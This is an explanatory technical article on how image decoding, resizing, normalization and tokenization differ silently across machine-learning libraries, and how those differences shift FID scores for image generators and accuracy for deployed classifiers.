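# Silent preprocessing differences between machine-learning libraries

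## How inputs are prepared and why libraries give different results

Preprocessing is everything software does to a raw input, such as a photograph or a sentence, before a machine-learning model receives it. For an image, the software decodes the file, resizes the picture and rescales its pixel values. For text, it splits the text into pieces and replaces each piece with an integer. Programmers usually call a library for these steps, and several libraries offer a function with the same name for the same step. A silent difference occurs when two such functions return different outputs for the same input and neither reports an error.

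A user of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, described one such difference on the library's forum, in the thread *Unexpected Behavior in Inference Transforms of Pretrained Models*. The user loaded ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and ran the same photograph twice through the preprocessing function that comes with its trained weights. The user first passed the photograph as an image object from PIL, the Python Imaging Library (Pillow is its maintained successor), and then converted it to a tensor, the array of numbers that a model receives, before passing it again. The function returned different pixels the second time.

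The user then found a cause in the documentation. When PIL shrinks an image, it applies antialiasing, which averages over enough original pixels that fine detail does not turn into false patterns. The code for tensors did not do this by default. The *Resize* page for version 0.16 of torchvision, PyTorch's image library, includes a warning that the difference "may lead to significant differences in the performance of a network". Antialiasing may not explain the whole difference, though, because the user had tried resizing the tensor with and without it, and neither result exactly matched the PIL image. Rounding probably accounts for some of the remaining difference, since a PIL image holds whole numbers from 0 to 255 and the converted tensor holds fractions.

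### From photograph to tensor

Most photographs reach a model as JPEG files, which must be decoded into pixels. A JPEG encoder splits the picture into a brightness channel, Y, and two color channels, Cb and Cr. It then cuts each channel into blocks of eight by eight samples and stores each block as rounded strengths of a fixed set of wave patterns. The decoder rebuilds the blocks from these patterns, enlarges the color channels (most files store them at a lower resolution than the brightness channel), and converts the three channels into red, green and blue.

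Two correct decoders can produce different pixels from the same JPEG file. In *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking*, Li, Dakkak and colleagues (2019) note that the JPEG standard does not require decoders to agree bit for bit. JPEG's wave patterns are cosines, which a computer can only approximate, and programmers trade accuracy against speed. The common decoding library libjpeg offers a fast integer method and an accurate one. Li and colleagues found that TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, defaulted to one or the other depending on the system. PIL used the accurate method, and OpenCV, a large computer-vision library, might not use libjpeg.

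The color conversion varies too. To get red, PIL adds 1.402 × (Cr − 128) to the brightness, while OpenCV adds 1.403 × (Cr − 128). For a pixel with Cr = 174, PIL adds 64.492 and OpenCV adds 64.538, so after rounding, OpenCV's red value is one step higher. The two formulas never differ by more than about 0.13, so the constants alone can change a red value by at most one step out of 255. Larger differences must come from the wave patterns or from enlarging the color channels. Li and colleagues compared PIL and OpenCV on an actual image and found inconsistent values at edge pixels of very high or low intensity, which they consider more interesting for tasks such as object detection.

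Decoding also leaves some conventions open. A phone held sideways often saves the picture unrotated and adds an orientation tag. According to Pillow's *Concepts*, the library keeps that tag with the image and leaves the rotation to a separate function, so a program that never calls the function gives the model a sideways photograph. OpenCV, for historical reasons, returns the colors in the order blue, green, red, while PyTorch and TensorFlow models mostly expect red first. The tensor's layout can also differ, listing all the values for one color before the next or keeping each pixel's three color values together. Li and colleagues fed one image in both layouts to Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on the second, and got very different predictions.

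Resizing and cropping come next, in either order. The usual preprocessing for Inception-v3 keeps the central 87.5% of the picture and resizes that to 299 by 299 pixels. Without the crop, the tensor still has the right shape, but the subject is smaller and the margins are included. Li and colleagues expect this to matter most when the margins carry meaning, as with framed paintings. The result also depends on how the size is specified. In torchvision, a single number sets the shorter side and keeps the proportions, so a 600 by 400 photograph resized to 299 becomes about 448 by 299. The pair (299, 299) squeezes the same photograph into a square.

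The last step is normalization, which shifts and scales the pixel values to the range that the model saw in training. Under one common convention the software divides each value by 255, subtracts the average for that color over ImageNet (the large collection of labelled photographs on which most classifiers train) and divides by the standard deviation. For red these two figures are 0.485 and 0.229, so a pixel of value 128 becomes

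(128/255 − 0.485) / 0.229 ≈ 0.074.

Another convention scales everything to the range from −1 to 1, so the same pixel becomes 128/127.5 − 1 ≈ 0.004. The two results are close only because 128 lies near the middle of the range. A white pixel becomes 2.25 under the first convention and 1 under the second, and a black one becomes −2.12 and −1. If a model was trained with the ImageNet figures, inputs scaled from −1 to 1 therefore have less than half the contrast it was trained on.

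The order of operations also matters. Li and colleagues got different results depending on whether they normalized an image before or after converting its values from bytes to fractions.

These differences produce tensors with the right dimensions but the wrong values, so the evaluation finishes and some of the predictions are wrong. The user is not alerted to the mistake, as they would be if the tensor had the wrong dimensions and the model did not run. Li and colleagues call such mistakes "silent errors". Their demonstrations mostly use single images, so they show that these errors happen but do not measure how often.

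### Resizing as a weighted sum

Of all the image steps, resizing leaves the most room for disagreement. Consider a single row of eight pixels with two bright bars in it:

0, 255, 255, 0, 0, 255, 255, 0

A program has to shrink this row to two pixels. It could take the first pixel of each group of four, which gives 0 and 0, a black row. It could interpolate between the middle two pixels of each group, which gives 255 and 255, a white row. Or it could average all four, which gives 127.5 and 127.5, a mid-gray row. Ordinary images store whole numbers, so the program must then round these values. Pillow adds 0.5 and drops the fraction, so it stores 128, while a program that only dropped the fraction would store 127.

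All three methods are instances of one procedure, which Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, lays out in four phases. The software finds where each output pixel falls on the input grid, collects the input pixels near that spot, gives each of them a weight that depends on its distance, and adds up the weighted values:

output(n) = Σ K(G(n) − m) × input(m)

Here m runs over the input pixels, G(n) is the position of output pixel n on the input grid, and K is the kernel, the function that turns a distance into a weight. The weights for each output pixel should add up to one so that resizing doesn't change the image's brightness. Libraries can differ in G, K and whether they widen K when shrinking an image.

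The grid comes first. If input and output share the same center, then for a scale factor s (here 2/8, or 1/4) the position is

G(n) = n/s + ½(1/s − 1),

which gives 1.5 and 5.5 for the example row, counting from zero at the center of the first pixel. Each position lies exactly between two white pixels, and interpolation returns 255. A library could also use G(n) = n/s. The positions are then 0 and 4, both of them black pixels, and the very same interpolation returns 0. So a shift of one and a half pixels in the grid turns the white row black.

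Pillow follows the centered rule, placing the center of the first pixel at (0.5, 0.5) and computing every position from there. *Introduction to Bicubic Interpolation for Implementation Engineers* (2026) reports that OpenCV's resize function does the same, but cautions that official documentation sometimes omits such details. Agreement in one mode does not guarantee agreement in the others. OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations*, for version 5.0, lists two nearest-neighbor modes and describes only the one with "exact" in its name as matching PIL, scikit-image and Matlab.

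The kernel is the choice that users see, because they pick it by name. A box kernel gives equal weight to every pixel within reach. The bilinear kernel is a triangle, with weights that fall in a straight line to zero at a distance of one pixel. Bicubic reaches two pixels and dips below zero on the way, which sharpens edges, and Lanczos reaches three pixels in Pillow. The name "bicubic" does not fix the curve. With x for the distance, its formula is

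K(x) = (a + 2)x³ − (a + 3)x² + 1 for x below 1,
K(x) = ax³ − 5ax² + 8ax − 4a for x from 1 to 2,

and a is a constant that the programmer chooses. Pillow's *Resample.c*, in an older release of the library, sets a to −0.5. In recent source code for image warping, OpenCV sets it to −0.75. PyTorch's routine for cubic coefficients uses −0.75 as well, according to Modular's *cubic_kernel*, the documentation of a function that the software company Modular wrote to reproduce PyTorch's results. Secondary descriptions are a poor guide here. Modular's own page describes −0.75 as a variant of the Catmull-Rom curve, a name that normally belongs to −0.5.

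Bicubic interpolation can give different results depending on the constant a. Suppose an output pixel falls halfway between the middle two of four input pixels with the values 100, 200, 200 and 100. With a = −0.5, the middle pixels get a weight of 0.5625 each and the outer ones −0.0625, so the result is 212.5. With a = −0.75, the weights are 0.59375 and −0.09375, and the result is 218.75.

The third choice does the most damage when an image shrinks a lot. A bilinear kernel of fixed width covers only the two pixels around each position, so in the example row it includes two white pixels and leaves out the black ones on either side. Fine detail that falls between the sampling points disappears or turns into a coarse pattern that was never in the scene, an effect called aliasing. The remedy is to widen the kernel in proportion to the reduction, so that every input pixel contributes to at least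 one output pixel.

Pillow's code stretches the filter whenever the image gets smaller. For the first output pixel of the example row, it stretches the triangle fourfold, so that it covers six input pixels. Their weights are 0.625, 0.875, 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, which add up to 3.5. The white pixels account for 1.875 of that total, so the result is 255 × 1.875/3.5, or 137 after rounding. A fixed-width bilinear kernel on the same grid gives 255.

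In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) used several libraries to shrink a picture of a circle by a factor of eight. PIL's bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos filters kept a smooth outline, while OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch with default settings left a broken one, close to what naive subsampling produces. They also shrank 300 face photographs, enlarged them again and measured their similarity to the originals. The fixed-width filters lost more of the picture, and at a reduction of 64 they were hardly better than picking single pixels. These differences between filters also change FID, the standard score for image generators.

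### What each library does unless told otherwise

Libraries differ in their default kernel and kernel width, and these defaults have changed over time. Pillow's resize function uses bicubic for ordinary images, according to the tutorial *Image resize*, and always widens the kernel. OpenCV 5.0 defaults to bilinear. Its documentation recommends another mode, INTER_AREA, for shrinking, but the user has to select it.

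torchvision's default is bilinear, with a history. In version 0.12, PyTorch always antialiased PIL images and left antialiasing off for tensors unless the user switched it on. PyTorch's *Resize* page for the current interface records that the default changed in version 0.17, so that the two input types would behave consistently. A program that never mentions antialiasing can therefore produce different tensors before and after an upgrade. TensorFlow 2 had an antialiasing option in 2021, and it was off by default.

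Applied to the example row, these rules give the following results.

| Call | Kernel | Widens when shrinking | Both output pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, default | bicubic, a = −0.5 | yes | 134 |
| Pillow, bilinear | bilinear | yes | 137 |
| Pillow, box | box | yes | 128 |
| OpenCV 5.0, default | bilinear | no | 255 |
| torchvision 0.12, tensor, default | bilinear | no | 255 |
| torchvision 0.17 or later, tensor, default | bilinear | yes | about 137 |

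The row is an extreme case because its detail is as fine and high in contrast as eight pixels allow. For a patch of clear sky, every line of the table would show the same number. Photographs fall between these extremes, with most of the differences in hair, text, fabric and foliage.

The same kernel name can give different results. The *resize* function in PaddlePaddle, Baidu's machine-learning library, accepts "bilinear" and passes the job to Pillow or OpenCV, depending on which backend is active. On the example row, the output is 137 with one backend and 255 with the other. The word also has two meanings within Pillow. According to its documentation, bilinear interpolation uses all the pixels that may contribute to the output when resizing, but only a two-by-two square of pixels in other transformations.

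Parmar and colleagues argue from signal processing that the kernel should stretch, because one that does not lets through detail that the smaller image cannot represent. This is hard to dispute as a claim about image quality. However, Shocher shows that stretching is not fully consistent either, since two reductions by half generally do not equal one reduction to a quarter. In the example row, two halvings with Pillow's bilinear filter end at 136, while a single quartering ends at 137. Shocher also shows that the usual stretching rule does not correspond to any physical camera.

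Image quality is the wrong basis for choosing a resize method for a finished model. A classifier trained on jagged images has adapted to them, so a higher-quality resize can make its predictions worse. Engineers can lose accuracy this way when they move a classifier from training software to deployment software. PyTorch therefore advised using the same type of input for training and serving, but did not recommend a particular type.

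### From sentence to tokens

A language model takes integers as input, and a tokenizer converts text into those integers. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, allows "é" to be stored as a single code or as a plain "e" followed by a code for the accent. The two look identical on screen. Unicode normalization converts them to one form, and the standard defines several variants of it. The mildest only unify encodings like these. The stronger ones also replace special characters with plain counterparts, so "10²" becomes "102". If one tokenizer applies a stronger variant and another skips it, the same input can reach their later steps as different text.

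Next the tokenizer splits the text into chunks, usually numbers, punctuation and words with the preceding space attached. The following step never joins characters across a chunk boundary, so the split limits which tokens are possible. For example, a program that keeps "2026" whole can encode it as a single token if its vocabulary has one, but a program that cuts it after three digits needs at least two.

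The next step is merging. In byte-pair encoding, the most common method, the tokenizer starts from single characters or bytes and joins neighboring pairs according to a ranked list of rules derived from training text. Suppose the first rule joins "o" and "w", and the second joins "l" and "o". Applied in that order to the word "low", the first rule produces "l" and "ow", which leaves nothing for the second to join. A program that scanned from the left and applied whichever rule fitted first would produce "lo" and "w" instead. Both pairs spell "low", so a test that only turned the tokens back into text would pass this program, even though the model learned from "l" and "ow".

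The tokenizer looks up each piece in its vocabulary and replaces it with an integer. It may also add special tokens, which mark things such as the beginning of a document or the end of a speaker's turn instead of representing text. For a conversation, a chat template wraps each message in markers for its role (system, user or assistant) before tokenization. The template and the tokenizer can each add the marker for the beginning, and if both do, the model receives it twice.

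A pixel with a red value of 201 instead of 200 is nearly the same input, but token 5,001 is no closer in meaning to token 5,000 than any other token is. One changed split can also alter how many tokens the model receives. However, a tokenizer has an exactly right answer, which is whatever the tokenizer used in training would produce, while a JPEG decoder does not. Mismatches between tokenizers that should agree are therefore easier to call errors.

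### Defaults, defensible variants and bugs

Silent differences have three causes, and each calls for a different repair.

Some differences come from defaults: both libraries can do the same thing, but they behave differently when the programmer leaves an option unset. Examples include antialiasing in torchvision before version 0.17 and OpenCV's blue-first color order. Setting the option explicitly, or adding one line that reorders the colors, removes the difference.

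Other differences come from implementations that are each defensible, such as the two JPEG color formulas and the two bicubic constants. Neither version is documented as wrong, and often no option would make them agree. A user who needs identical tensors then has to run the same library in both places, or measure the difference and decide whether it is tolerable.

The rest are bugs, where code departs from its documentation or from what its developers intended. In *PIL bug*, David (2010), a user who signed with only a first name, reported two errors in PIL to the library's mailing list. The bicubic formula added 8 where it should have added 8a. The same file also set the filter's reach to 0.5 for every magnification, and bicubic resizing looked close to bilinear. The function still returned a plausible picture, which is why a mistake of this kind can survive for a long time. The later *Resample.c*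 has the corrected factor.

These causes are not always easy to tell apart. PyTorch's old antialiasing behavior was documented, so it counts as a default by the definition above. But according to the current documentation, PyTorch's developers keep that setting only "for legacy reasons" and discourage its use, which makes it close to a bug.

Floating-point arithmetic inside the model can also make outputs differ, separately from preprocessing. Computers store floating-point numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the 1 is too small to register next to the large number, but it gives 1 when the subtraction is done first. Graphics processors split long sums in different ways, so the same model can return slightly different outputs for the same tensor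 on two machines. These differences usually start many thousands of times smaller than one step of pixel brightness, though they can grow as they pass through a network. Because they arise after preprocessing, engineers can distinguish them from preprocessing differences by saving the tensor or token list from both systems and comparing the two before the model runs. If the saved inputs match exactly, any remaining difference in the output comes from the model's own arithmetic or from later steps.

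## Image-generator scores that depend on the resizing function

Researchers compare image generators mainly by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which can change when only the resizing function changes. A generator has no correct answer to match, so FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A lower score means the two sets are more alike. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) attributes FID's popularity to its agreement with human inspection and its sensitivity to small changes such as slight blurring. Resizing functions also introduce small changes of this kind.

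### How FID works

The software passes every image through Inception-v3. Instead of the predicted label, it keeps 2,048 numbers from a late layer of the network, called features. It then fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions) to the features of each set. The fit consists of the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. FID is the distance between the two Gaussians:

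FID = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^½)

Symbols with hats refer to the generated images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, describe the result as the smallest average squared distance that the points of one Gaussian would have to move to turn it into the other.

With a single feature, the formula simplifies to (μ − μ̂)² + (σ − σ̂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in the real images, and mean 11 and standard deviation 3 in the generated ones, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

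Suppose another resizing function raises this feature by 1 in every image. If the software uses it only on the generated images, their mean becomes 12 and the FID rises to 4 + 1 = 5. If the software uses it on both sets, the means are still 1 apart and the FID is still 2. A function that halved the feature in both sets would give means of 5 and 5.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. The FID would fall to 0.5, although the generator is no better.

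### Where resizing and compression enter

Training at full resolution takes a lot of computation, so researchers often shrink the training images first. For FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs, they commonly reduce the images from 1024 pixels a side to 256. The resizing function they use changes the images the generator learns to imitate. They may also save the smaller copies as JPEG files, which adds compression artifacts.

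The generator's output is then saved to disk. Parmar and colleagues found that rounding its fractional pixel values to whole numbers changed FID by less than 0.01. Saving the output as JPEG has a much larger effect.

Finally, Inception-v3 expects images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the software resizes both sets again. Different programs may process the two sets, because one group often computes the features of the real images once and shares their mean and covariance. Other groups then process their generated images with whatever library they have.

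### Changing only the resizing function

In a paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2022, Parmar and colleagues compared six libraries: Pillow 8.0.1, OpenCV 4.5.5, TensorFlow 2.0, PyTorch 1.9, MXNet 1.8 and Keras 2.6.0. The six share four resizing implementations, because MXNet calls OpenCV to resize and Keras uses TensorFlow's code. As with the shrunken circle, only Pillow antialiased by default, except that every library adapted the width of the area filter (a box kernel).

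PyTorch users could encounter both behaviors in one project because many prepared training data with torchvision's Pillow-based function, while the popular FID code for PyTorch resized tensors.

In the main experiment, Parmar and colleagues shrank FFHQ photographs and the output of StyleGAN2, a face generator, from 1024 to 299 pixels. The table gives the FID in three comparisons. In the first two, the reference is the real photographs resized with Pillow's bicubic filter. In the third, the function named in the row resizes both sets.

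| Resizing function | The same real photographs, resized this way | Generated images, resized this way | Both sets resized this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Pillow bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The first column compares photographs with themselves, so its scores should all be zero. But real photographs resized with TensorFlow's function score 4.34, which puts them further from the reference than StyleGAN2's fakes are when Pillow resizes both sets of images (2.98). The scores of recent methods on FFHQ typically differed by less than 1. A researcher who resized StyleGAN2's images with TensorFlow and compared them with shared statistics computed using Pillow would have reported 7.45 instead of 2.98.

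When both sets of images go through the same function, most of the difference cancels, and the functions that alias give slightly better (lower) scores. The same happened on the other datasets, where switching from Pillow bicubic to TensorFlow bilinear lowered the score from 65.32 to 57.45 on MetFaces (faces in artworks), from 20.16 to 19.45 on photographs of dogs and from 5.13 to 4.93 on cats. Parmar and colleagues infer that antialiased images keep more of the original detail, so the metric can detect more of the generator's faults. The figures are consistent with this, but a lower score alone can't show which faults the metric missed.

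They also changed the function that prepares the training data. They shrank FFHQ to 256 pixels in four ways, trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version, and scored every model using Pillow bicubic resizing. Models trained on Pillow's images averaged 6.21, those trained on PyTorch's 5.13, and those trained on nearest-pixel images 4.82. Lower scores are better, so the nearest-pixel images, which were the worst training images, produced the best score. Each version gave the generator different images to imitate, so these scores do not rank the generators by quality. They suspect that the cleaner images are harder to model.

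*ContraGAN* (2020) missed this problem in an earlier check. Its appendix compared the TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of FID on CIFAR-10 and found scores of 10.308 and 10.304. But both versions use a bilinear filter of fixed width, so they have the same flaw. The test also could not expose that flaw, because CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and enlarging them to 299 pixels cannot cause aliasing.

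### Compression that improves the score

A photograph looks the same to most viewers after JPEG compression at quality 75, Pillow's default. When Parmar and colleagues compressed 256-pixel FFHQ photographs this way, the FID between the compressed photographs and the originals was about 21, roughly seven times StyleGAN2's score. *Wuerstchen* (2023), which introduced a text-to-image model, includes a similar test on COCO photographs. Compression alone, at quality 70, gave an FID of 10.5, which is within the range of scores the paper reports for generated images.

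Compressing the generated images improves the score, instead of worsening it, when the training images are themselves JPEG files. The church photographs in LSUN, another common dataset, were already JPEGs of quality 75 when Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on them. The model's output scored 4.00 when they saved it without loss as PNG files and 3.48 when they saved it as JPEGs of quality 87, an improvement of 13%.

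The real photographs contain compression artifacts that affect Inception-v3's features. The generator learned to reproduce only some of these artifacts. Compressing its output adds more of them, which moves the generated features closer to the real ones. This would also explain why the best quality setting was 87 and not 75, since the output already had some of the artifacts and needed only lighter compression.

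*Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling* (2024) reports a larger effect. It compares 42,000 bird pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a dataset of JPEG photographs. Compressing the generated pictures at quality 80, which discards information, lowered the FID from 13.29 to 6.47.

*Learning Realistic Human Reposing using Cyclic Self-Supervision* (2021) reports that researchers commonly save generated images as JPEGs before scoring them. A group that does this to save disk space can unintentionally score better than a group that uses PNG, even if their generators are identical. The same weakness can be exploited deliberately, as in *AdvFD* (2026), where researchers trained a noise pattern to lower FID. It brought the score down from 3.31 to 2.56 while leaving clearly visible artifacts in the images.

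### clean-fid and the order of the models

Parmar and colleagues released the clean-fid package, which resizes both sets with Pillow's bicubic filter and supplies precomputed statistics for common datasets. They also recommend storing new training sets as PNG files. The package has two legacy modes for comparison with older papers. According to PyPI's *clean-fid for Evaluating Generative Models*, the legacy modes reproduce the earlier PyTorch scores to within about 0.000002 and the earlier TensorFlow scores to within about 0.00002.

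The same page provides the best evidence on whether the rankings were wrong, because it lists old and new scores for dozens of published models. The rankings mostly stay the same. Eight StyleGAN2 variants and competitors trained on FFHQ at 256 pixels keep the same order when their scores are recomputed. The best model's score changes from 3.29 to 3.40, and the worst model's from 6.19 to 6.62. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the better of two training methods stays ahead in every comparison.

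Two models do swap ranks at 1024 pixels. One moves from 4.39 to 4.77 and the other from 4.34 to 4.78, but the gaps between the two models are too small to mean much. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same generator many times with different random seeds and found that its FID had a standard deviation of about 1.3%. They advise treating any smaller gap as inconclusive. They studied a different kind of generator, but their result suggests that neither ordering of these two models is reliable.

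The one larger reversal is between MUNIT and DRIT, two programs that turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. MUNIT originally led with a score of 133.8 to DRIT's 140.0 (lower is better), but with clean-fid DRIT leads with 99.56 to MUNIT's 120.48. The original comparison used JPEG files, so the maintainers retrained both models and saved the output as PNG. The retraining, file format and resizing all changed at once, so any of them could have caused the reversal.

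Parmar and colleagues show that resizing alone can change which model a researcher selects. When they scored successive checkpoints (saved versions) of MUNIT during training, the best one depended on whether the resizing function antialiased. The same was true of several StyleGAN2 models trained on only 2,000 faces. These examples don't establish how often the choice changes. The horse-to-zebra benchmark in clean-fid has 140 real and 120 translated images, far below the 50,000 that Borji considers usual for a reliable FID, so small FID differences between checkpoints are doubtful whichever resizing function is used.

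Comparing scores from different papers is riskier. StyleGAN2's best version on full-size FFHQ scores 2.83 with the old code and 3.06 with clean-fid. This 8% gap is about six times the variation that Dufour and colleagues found from retraining. A researcher who copied the first number from an old paper and computed a new model's score with clean-fid could reject a better generator.

A fixed correction would not help, because the new scores are higher on most datasets but lower on the horse-to-zebra task, where the leading method's score falls from 45.51 to 43.71. On CIFAR-10, the score of one model trained on a fifth of the data rises from 23.01 to 29.49, even though those images are enlarged and so can't alias. The likely cause is the switch from a bilinear to a bicubic filter, which is a defensible choice rather than a bug fix.

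The Inception-v3 weights also have to match. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) reports an FID of 5.30 with TensorFlow's copy of the network and 3.69 with PyTorch's, because the two copies have different weights.

### What researchers use now

clean-fid found users but did not replace the older code. Ecosyste.ms' *clean-fid for Evaluating Generative Models* lists 1,045 GitHub stars for it in April 2025. Ecosyste.ms had already counted 2,957 for pytorch-fid, the older PyTorch package, in March 2024. Stars measure attention more than use, and some people use clean-fid's method through other software: pyiqa, a library of image-quality measures, borrows its code, and a scoring tool called ptfid on GitHub offers its resizing as an option. The latest release listed by piwheels' *clean-fid* dates from December 2022.

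Many recent papers on image generators state how they computed FID, and the methods differ. For ImageNet pictures at 256 pixels, a common choice is the protocol of ADM, a 2021 diffusion model with published code and reference images. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025), *Elucidating Representation Degradation Problem in Diffusion Model Training* (2026) and *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) all follow it. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) specifies a version of the torch-fidelity package and lists the source of every set of reference statistics. *Adaptive Fused Prior Transfer for Controllable Generative Image Compression* (2026) specifies version 0.3.0 of pytorch-fid. *Logical Guidance of Stochastic Interpolants* (2026) resizes all images to 128 pixels and then uses torchmetrics.

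None of these six papers names clean-fid as its protocol, though they are not a survey of the field. One reason to stay with older code is comparability with published numbers. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) uses pytorch-fid's network and weights for this reason. Each new paper that makes this choice adds more old-style scores, which makes it harder for the next paper to switch.

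The effect of not switching depends on image size. Resizing a 256-pixel image to 299 pixels enlarges it, so aliasing can arise only earlier, during dataset preparation. Aliasing is a greater risk for high-resolution generators, whose images must be shrunk. *RectifiedHR* (2025) uses pytorch-fid on large images shrunk to 299 pixels, which it calls "not ideal", and on 1024-pixel crops shrunk to the same size. Those crops shrink by the same factor as the FFHQ faces in Parmar and colleagues' main experiment.

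Newer metrics also resize images, since their networks need inputs of a fixed size. Parmar and colleagues found that the Kernel Inception Distance, which compares Inception features without fitting Gaussians, was even more sensitive to resizing, in relative terms, than the Fréchet Inception Distance. Changing the resizing function on real photographs changed the kernel score about eight times as much as replacing the photographs with StyleGAN2 images.

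Several groups now replace Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and keep the Fréchet formula. Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026), in *GPIC*, adopted this score, FD-DINOv2, for their new benchmark because some generators already get a better FID on ImageNet than held-out real photographs do. The score appears to resist compression, since it stayed between 397.0 and 401.5 in the bird experiment, where JPEG halved FID. That experiment did not vary the resizing function, so it does not show whether the score is equally tolerant of aliasing. Chandrasegaran and colleagues reduce the risk of inconsistent resizing by publishing evaluation code and reference statistics for a million test images.

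Other researchers average the score over several networks to make it harder to game. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) proposes using six networks. Each network needs its own correctly prepared input, so adding networks creates more chances for a preprocessing mismatch. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) reports scores from two evaluators, an official script and a program that runs during training. Both compute a Fréchet distance on Inception features, but the paper warns that the result from the program used during training "is not the official FID".

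## Image classifiers moved from training software to deployment software

Researchers can directly measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when a library changes because its outputs, unlike an image generator's, can be checked against correct answers. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice of label is right. Engineers often train a classifier with one set of libraries and run it with another. For example, a training server can use Pillow, but the chip in a camera may not support it.

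The broadest measurement is *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark from the AI company SenseTime and two universities. The researchers trained 26 classifiers on ImageNet images prepared with DALI, Nvidia's data-loading library. They then tested each classifier on images prepared with three other decoders (Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg), eleven resizing methods from Pillow and OpenCV, and a color conversion that video hardware often performs.

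ResNet-50 scored 76.39% with its training software. Using other image decoders lowered its score by 0.98 percentage points on average, and using other resizing methods lowered it by 0.75. MCUNet, a tiny network for a chip with 320 kilobytes of memory, lost 4.02 points on average with other resizing methods and 9.31 with the worst one.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy with training software (%) | Mean loss, other decoders | Mean loss, other resizers | Largest loss, other resizers | Loss with all changes combined |
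|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.40 | 0.41 | 4.02 | 9.31 | 9.97 |
| MobileNetV2, half width | 64.94 | 1.98 | 2.04 | 3.14 | 5.81 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.69 | 3.95 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 2.32 |
| ViT-Base | 84.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 2.89 |

Within a family of networks, the larger ones usually lost less from resizing. The smallest ResNet lost 2.11 points on average, and the largest lost 0.62. The color conversion, from red, green and blue to brightness and color channels and back, lowered scores by at most 0.26 points for convolutional networks (the older design, which includes ResNet), but by 1.21 for one transformer (a newer design, which includes ViT).

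### What the loss figures include

*SysNoise* reports losses of up to 9.97 points for classification and 10.67 for object detection. These totals combine preprocessing with changes inside the model. For example, quantization stores the model's numbers as 8-bit integers to save memory and time, and pooling layers, which shrink the data inside the network, can round their output size up or down.

The distinction hardly matters for MCUNet, since resizing alone accounts for up to 9.31 of the 9.97 points, but it matters a lot for ResNet-50, whose largest resizing loss is 1.69 points, less than half of the combined 3.95. ResNet-50 lost only 0.06 points from quantization alone, but adding quantization to the other changes lowered its score by 1.09. The detection figure is for a model called Faster R-CNN and is measured in mean average precision, the standard detection score. Resizing lowered that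 score by at most 3.15 points and decoding by almost nothing. Most of the remaining loss came from changes inside the model and from the code that calculates the final boxes.

Changes inside the model can be as silent as preprocessing differences. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) describes a network on an RP2040 microcontroller whose results diverged from the reference at an averaging layer. Its outputs still added up to one, and its predicted class usually matched the reference.

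*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same project, gives separate scores for each decoding library. The half-width MobileNetV2 scored 64.94% with DALI and between 62.94% and 62.98% with OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg. Scores with the last three differed by at most 0.04 percentage points, so nearly all of the decoding loss came from switching from DALI to another library.

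Some of that loss probably comes from resizing. Wang and colleagues used Pillow's bilinear filter whenever they compared decoders. Their ResNet-50 scored 78.14% with DALI and about 77.4% with each of the other decoders followed by that filter. It scored 78.00% with OpenCV's bilinear filter, again without DALI as the decoder. Changing the filter should not have recovered most of the loss if the decoder had caused all of it. The same change recovered a little under half of the half-width MobileNetV2's loss.

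The decoding and resizing columns in the table therefore overlap, and adding them would count some of the loss twice. The losses for the four MobileNetV2 models in *SysNoise* match the 2021 scores to the second decimal, so the later paper has the same overlap. The largest resizing loss is a better estimate of the total loss from preprocessing.

### Training with one resizer and testing with another

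A second experiment, which appears in both papers, isolates the effect of resizing better. The researchers trained a separate ResNet-50 with each of six resizing functions and tested every model with all six. The table shows four of the six test conditions, and its last column gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy over all six.

| Resizer in training | Tested with Pillow bilinear | Tested with Pillow bicubic | Tested with OpenCV bilinear | Tested with OpenCV nearest | Standard deviation |
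|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.57 | 76.51 | 75.35 | 72.09 | 2.02 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.84 | 76.45 | 76.68 | 75.25 | 0.63 |
| OpenCV nearest | 74.82 | 75.47 | 76.08 | 76.09 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of resizers | 76.15 | 76.34 | 76.44 | 75.79 | 0.27 |

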